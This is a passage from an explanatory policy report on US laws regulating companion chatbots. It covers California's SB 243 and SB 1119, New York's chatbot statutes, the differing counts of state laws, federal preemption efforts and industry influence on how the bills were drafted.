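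The dispute is over the phrase "not foreseeably capable." Developers can make harmful output from a language model rare, but they can't easily show that no child will ever elicit it. Common Sense Media's own testers had shown how readily companion chatbots produce such output when pushed. A literal reading could therefore have kept nearly every general chatbot away from minors, as Newsom feared. A court might have read "foreseeably" more leniently, but a company would have had to launch a product for children without knowing whether it would.

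### Objections to SB 243

Child safety groups thought the final bill was too weak. Its duties toward minors apply only if the operator knows a user's age, which gives companies some reason not to find out. The law also does not limit design that encourages emotional dependence. The best defense of the law is that its crisis protocol, the part most closely tied to the deaths, applies regardless of age, and that a law with modest duties could pass by large majorities and be strengthened later. Padilla returned with a stronger bill within months, which gives that defense reasonable support.

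Others thought the law was too broad. Business groups wanted a clearer definition, and the newsletter Creativity Machine's *Regulating AI "Companion Chatbots"* noted that SB 243 reaches any company in the world whose chatbot is available to Californians and has no size threshold, so a two-person startup has the same duties as OpenAI. Those duties are fairly light, since a small developer can show a notice and a hotline number at little cost, though reliably detecting suicidal language is harder. A definition limited to products sold as companions would also probably have missed ChatGPT, the chatbot Adam Raine confided in.

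The free speech objection is that the required notices compel companies to speak, and that the limits on suicide-related and sexual content restrict what a chatbot may produce. To defend the notices, the state can cite Supreme Court precedent that lets governments require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services. "You are talking to an AI" fits that description well, but the warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is closer to an opinion. The trade group NetChoice is challenging a comparable requirement in another California law, which will put mental health warnings on social media, and argues that the state can't make services "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

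The content limits raise a question that the judge in Garcia's case left open, whether a chatbot's output is speech. If it is, the suicide provision is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the other limit, because it applies to adults and could restrict discussion of suicide in fiction or history. The state would argue that preventing suicide is a compelling interest and that the law requires a protocol but doesn't ban the topic.

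The federal government may also challenge these laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws on free speech and interstate commerce grounds, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws RAISE the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The order does not itself override any state law.

### Enforcement and company changes

Few signs of enforcement under either law had emerged by early December 2026. One private suit in Los Angeles appears to rely on SB 243. A mother is suing Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, which makes the chatbot app PolyBuzz, over explicit conversations she says her 9-year-old daughter had after downloading the app through a YouTube ad. Focal News' *Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Maker* (2026) reports that the suit cites "California's new chatbot law," presumably SB 243, since the state's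 later chatbot law was not yet in force. To use the limits on sexual content, the mother would need to show that the operator knew her daughter was a minor. Her negligence and product liability claims don't depend on that provision, which may be why the suit includes them.

State governments have mostly used older laws. In October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts under consumer protection laws, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The attorneys general of California and New York were not among them.

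Companies have changed their products, but the changes are hard to attribute to the two laws. Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025, 16 days after Newsom signed SB 243, that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Neither law required this, and the company was also facing lawsuits and a federal inquiry. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter safeguards and parental controls, in August 2026, while California was considering its next bill.

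### The 2026 follow-up laws

That bill was Padilla's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI took part in the negotiations and supported the result. The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but no longer lets operators avoid the rules for minors by not knowing a user's age (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections.

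Most of the new duties start on July 1, 2027. For children, the default settings must turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations, and must limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from doing any of 14 things, such as simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be human or to have emotions, and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. From 2029, operators must also undergo independent audits, a requirement dropped from the final SB 243. Companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032.

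Much of AB 1064's list reappears here, but the standard is "reasonable measures" instead of "not foreseeably capable." A company can therefore comply even if its chatbot sometimes fails, which addresses Newsom's main objection to the vetoed bill.

When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the California law lets an operator choose between notifying a linked parent and connecting the child directly to a crisis line. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Press coverage has overstated this duty. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

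The new law also appears to leave a gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's three duties toward known minors without delaying the deletion, so they should lapse when the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Most of their replacements begin six months later. During those six months, California's chatbot laws would not require break reminders or limits on sexual content for minors. The crisis protocol and the general AI disclosure stay in force.

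The new law also lets public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A child or parent can sue for actual damages, but not for SB 243's $1,000 minimum, and must show serious distress if the harm is emotional.

Two other California bills were less certain to become law. SB 300, which would amend the same section of SB 243, passed the Senate in January 2026 and was pending in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026). AB 2023, which has provisions similar to SB 1119's, was moving through Assembly committees in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *California SB 1119 AB 2023 Child Safety Chatbot 2026* (2026).

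New York went further on October 28, 2026, when Governor Hochul signed S 9051, which adds an Article 48 on minors and leaves Article 47 in place. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses." A general assistant qualifies with no need to argue about its design, and the exclusion for research and efficiency tools applies only if the system can't respond on other topics. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, which gives companies about two months to prepare, including by offering more than one way to check a user's age (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

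Article 48 prohibits 12 kinds of "unsafe" features for minors, including flattery, personal opinions, claims of human emotion, and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Unlike S 5668, the law has no parental consent option. It also has no general "reasonable measures" standard like California's, which makes it more like AB 1064 than SB 1119.

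In New York, the assistant may not use personal matters that the 15-year-old in the example shared in an earlier session, or ask about feelings unprompted. Asking about feelings unprompted is one of the behaviors that define an AI companion under Article 47. In California, from July, a parent could turn the memory back on, subject to safeguards, and extend the time limits.

Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, considers the New York law stronger than any other state's on children and AI, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behavior. For example, telling a student that an essay is good could be honest feedback or prohibited flattery, and the statute has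 no test for telling them apart. California's version bars only praise that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context," and New York's attorney general can write regulations that could draw a similar line.

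## How many chatbot laws 2025 produced

States enacted two laws on companion chatbots in 2025, California's SB 243 and New York's Article 47. Maine, New Hampshire and Utah passed laws that name chatbots but don't single out companion chatbots, and Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy without defining chatbots. The total is two, five or seven, depending on which groups a tracker includes.

### The published tallies

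The Transparency Coalition counted four states with new chatbot laws: California, Maine, New York and Utah. The law firm Cooley counted "at least six states." The Future of Privacy Forum has twice reported five laws, but it did not include the same five each time.

In October 2025, Gluck and colleagues wrote that states had enacted five chatbot bills: California's SB 243 and AB 1064, Maine's LD 1727, New York's S 3008 and Utah's HB 452. In an endnote, they explained that "enacted" included bills that had passed both chambers and were awaiting a governor's signature. Their supplement listed 11 signed bills separately from nine unsigned ones, and both California bills were in the unsigned group, so only three of the five were law at that point. Newsom then signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, which left four laws, in the same four states that the Transparency Coalition named.

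By March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was again reporting five chatbot laws, with New Hampshire's HB 143 in place of AB 1064. HB 143 is not among the 20 enacted bills in the October supplement, perhaps because it makes chatbot providers liable for endangering the welfare of a child, which is a crime, and Gluck and colleagues left out bills that update criminal law. Anyone who still quotes the October list is counting AB 1064, which was vetoed, even though the total is the same.

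The five bills that Manatt Health counted by June 30, 2025 are a different set again, because SB 243 had not yet passed.

Public Citizen's tracker, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, marks only two laws as "Enacted 2025," those of California and New York. The press release that announced the tracker reported three states with protections for minors, but that is not a count for 2025, since at least one of the three must have acted in 2026. Oregon and Washington are likely candidates because both were close to enacting laws in March of that year. The release names no states and has no date, but *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026) reported the same figure on April 16, 2026. A later version of that article has a correction notice that cites revised data from Public Citizen.

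### The five smaller laws

Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation*, a chart of state laws, summarizes all seven.

**Utah's HB 452**, in force since May 7, 2025, covers mental health chatbots. Suppliers must tell users they are talking to AI and label any advertisements during a conversation, and they may not sell or share identifiable health information. A supplier that keeps proper records and a detailed safety policy has an affirmative defense, a legal ground for defeating a claim. The chart lists the law as SB 452, which can make it look like a separate bill.

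Maine's LD 1727 took effect in September 2025. It bars businesses from using AI in consumer transactions in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are talking to a person, unless the business gives clear notice. The law does not specify when the notice must appear, and it does not require a crisis protocol.

New Hampshire's HB 143, in force since January 1, 2026, applies when a chatbot knowingly facilitates, encourages or recommends that a child engage in sexually explicit conduct, drug use, self-harm or violence. It includes a private right of action. The word "knowingly" could limit the law's reach, because a company rarely knows what its chatbot is telling a particular child.

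Illinois's HB 1806 limits licensed therapists to using AI mostly for support tasks such as preparing records. It also bars anyone from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, with exceptions for religious counseling, peer support and educational material. Gluck and colleagues think this may require developers of general-purpose models to add safeguards against people using the models as therapists.

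Nevada's AB 406 forbids AI providers from offering systems built to deliver professional mental health care, or from claiming that a system can deliver it. Licensed mental health providers may use AI only for administrative work, and public schools may not use it to do a school counselor's job.

### Three tests

| Law | Does it name chatbots? | Does it target companion chatbots? | Does it have duties specific to minors? |
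|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York S 3008 (Article 47) | Yes, as "AI companions" | Yes | No |
| Maine LD 1727 | Yes | No | No |
| New Hampshire HB 143 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Utah HB 452 | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois HB 1806 | No | No | No |
| Nevada AB 406 | No | No | No, apart from the rule for public schools |

Five laws pass the first test, the same five that the Future of Privacy Forum listed in March 2026. The Transparency Coalition lists four of them, omitting New Hampshire's. Two laws pass the second test, the same number that Public Citizen marks as enacted in 2025.

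The third test also gives two laws, but they are New Hampshire's and California's SB 243, which is the only law that passes all three tests. No published tally matches that pair. Counts of laws "protecting minors" often include New York's, which has no rules for minors, because the legislature passed it amid concern about children.

Cooley's count of "at least six" is consistent with including the AI therapy laws. Adding Illinois and Nevada to the Transparency Coalition's four states gives six, and adding New Hampshire gives seven. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* also groups companion and therapy laws together, but names only California, New York, Nevada and Utah. All but Nevada are also on the Coalition's list.

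The count could also be higher than seven. The Future of Privacy Forum cites laws in Illinois and Nevada as examples that apply to chatbots without defining them, and other states have similar laws. California's AB 489 lets regulators act against AI systems that claim to be licensed health professionals, as Megan Garcia says a chatbot did with her son. Texas's HB 149 restricts AI systems developed to encourage physical harm. Utah's SB 226 requires disclosure of AI in high-risk interactions, including mental health advice. Counting these three as chatbot laws would bring the total to ten, in eight states, but a category that broad would include much of consumer protection law on AI.

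### The count in 2026

Legislatures enacted many more companion chatbot laws in 2026. Pluribus News reported four new state chatbot laws by April (*Lawmakers weigh how best to safeguard kids on chatbots*) and six by May (*Teen harms fuel wave of laws targeting AI companions*). In June, *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states with such laws, including the two that enacted theirs in 2025. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) also included Hawaii.

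| Date in 2026 | Source | States with laws | Which states |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Public Citizen, reported by Hanson | 3 | Not named |
| May 20 | Public Citizen | 8 | California, New York, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Washington |
| June | Eichen and Leong | 11 | Those eight plus Colorado, Connecticut and Rhode Island |
| June 23 | Public Citizen | 11 | Those eight plus Colorado, Connecticut and Tennessee |
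| August | Gluck and Fryc | 15 | The 12 below plus Maine, New Hampshire and Utah |
| September 1 | Tobey and colleagues | 12 | Eichen and Leong's 11 plus Hawaii |

The two June counts have the same total but differ in what they include, as do the Future of Privacy Forum's counts of five. Public Citizen included Tennessee, which had made it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative, but not Rhode Island's bill. Eichen and Leong did the reverse. The count fell from 15 states in August to 12 in September because the August count included three states whose 2025 laws name chatbots but do not target companion chatbots.

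Even the figure of 12 depends on what counts as a companion chatbot law. According to Tobey and colleagues, the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction." Maine's 2025 law defines a chatbot in the same words, yet Maine is not among the 12. Its law differs in requiring only an AI disclosure, while all 12 require a crisis protocol as well. A consistent count based on definitions alone would either add Maine, for 13 states, or drop the five, for seven.

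Tobey and colleagues found that every law except New York's and Rhode Island's had extra protections for minors. Connecticut's unusually strict law, enacted in 2026, forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This is close to the standard in AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed in 2025. Public Citizen nevertheless puts Connecticut's law in its category for protection against "extreme harms" only, along with six of the other ten laws it listed as enacted in 2026 by June. The group promotes its own model bill, and its ratings reflect what that bill would cover.

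California's SB 1119 and New York's S 9051, both signed since September, came from states that already had companion chatbot laws. New York had also used its 2026 budget to ban companion chatbots for minors on social media platforms. With these three, 12 states have at least 15 companion chatbot laws, two of them from 2025. No other state appears to have enacted one by early December. Michigan's SB 760 had passed only one chamber in November, according to Gluck and Fryc, who by then counted nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states during the year.

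Tobey and colleagues list eight states with separate laws on mental health chatbots, and only Rhode Island is also among the 12. Adding the other seven and New Hampshire gives a broader count of 20 states with some law on chatbots or AI therapy.

### Federal preemption and the GUARD Act

The growth in 2026 came despite President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. The order created the Justice Department's task force and called for a national framework that would override state AI laws, but it asked Congress to spare state laws on "child safety protection." According to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), this exception cleared the way for chatbot laws in both Republican and Democratic states.

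The scope of the exception is less certain. Baker Botts describes it as removing child safety from the preemption framework entirely, and concludes that it likely shields the core of most chatbot bills. MultiState describes it more narrowly, as a request about what Congress should preempt. On that reading, the Justice Department could still sue over a chatbot law. The exception would also be less likely to cover New York's Article 47 than SB 243, because none of Article 47's duties are specific to children.

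The administration's early actions were against other kinds of AI law, though one involved child safety. In February 2026, the White House told Utah legislators that the state's AI Transparency Act (HB 286) was "an unfixable bill," Baker Botts reports. The bill, which would have required child safety plans, failed. In April, the Justice Department joined X.AI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act, which concerns discrimination by high-risk systems, and a court blocked enforcement within days, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The Federal Trade Commission had a March deadline to explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws, but in June its statement was more than two months late.

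Congress has not settled the matter. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would bar minors from companion chatbots and, according to Morrison Foerster, impose criminal penalties for systems that engage children in sexual or self-harm discussions. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when ABA Journal's *State Regulation* described it in the months after the executive order. Gluck and Fryc did not include it in their August 2026 list of federal chatbot bills that had passed a committee or chamber.

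Other federal bills have gone further. On June 29, 2026, the House passed the KIDS Act, a package of children's online safety measures that includes rules for chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced four competing proposals, and several senators called the House version "toothless," according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a general AI bill that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If it passed without an exception for child safety, it could undo many of the laws counted here.

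### Google and the drafting of state bills

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that several 2026 bills were built like Oregon's, with similarly worded exemptions for industry, and inferred that someone had coordinated them. Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Neither the company nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about Google's role in writing them. Hawaii and Nebraska later enacted chatbot laws, while Arizona's governor vetoed HB 2311.

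A September 2026 NPR headline described Google as "drafting" chatbot laws around the country, a stronger claim than saying it publicly supported them. NPR reported that the technology industry had contributed heavily to many state bills, and that some of the resulting laws exempt most of the popular chatbots. Many of the bills followed SB 243, which consumer advocates consider friendly to industry.

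Google has an interest in whether these laws cover general assistants, because its main chatbot, Gemini, is one. In March 2026 the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide, sued the company. They allege that he had developed a relationship with Gemini and that it encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google responded that AI models "are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline.

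NPR's account of the exemptions seems to conflict with Eichen and Leong, who describe the laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as the broadest. Those laws cover any conversational AI service open to the public that primarily simulates human conversation, whether or not its maker sells it as a companion. But Google could argue that Gemini falls outside this definition because it primarily answers questions and carries out tasks, with conversation only as the means. If courts agreed, these seemingly broad laws would leave out the assistants most teenagers use. An exemption of this kind is a better reason for concern than the industry's involvement alone, since companies often help write the rules that govern them and OpenAI took part openly in the negotiations over SB 1119.
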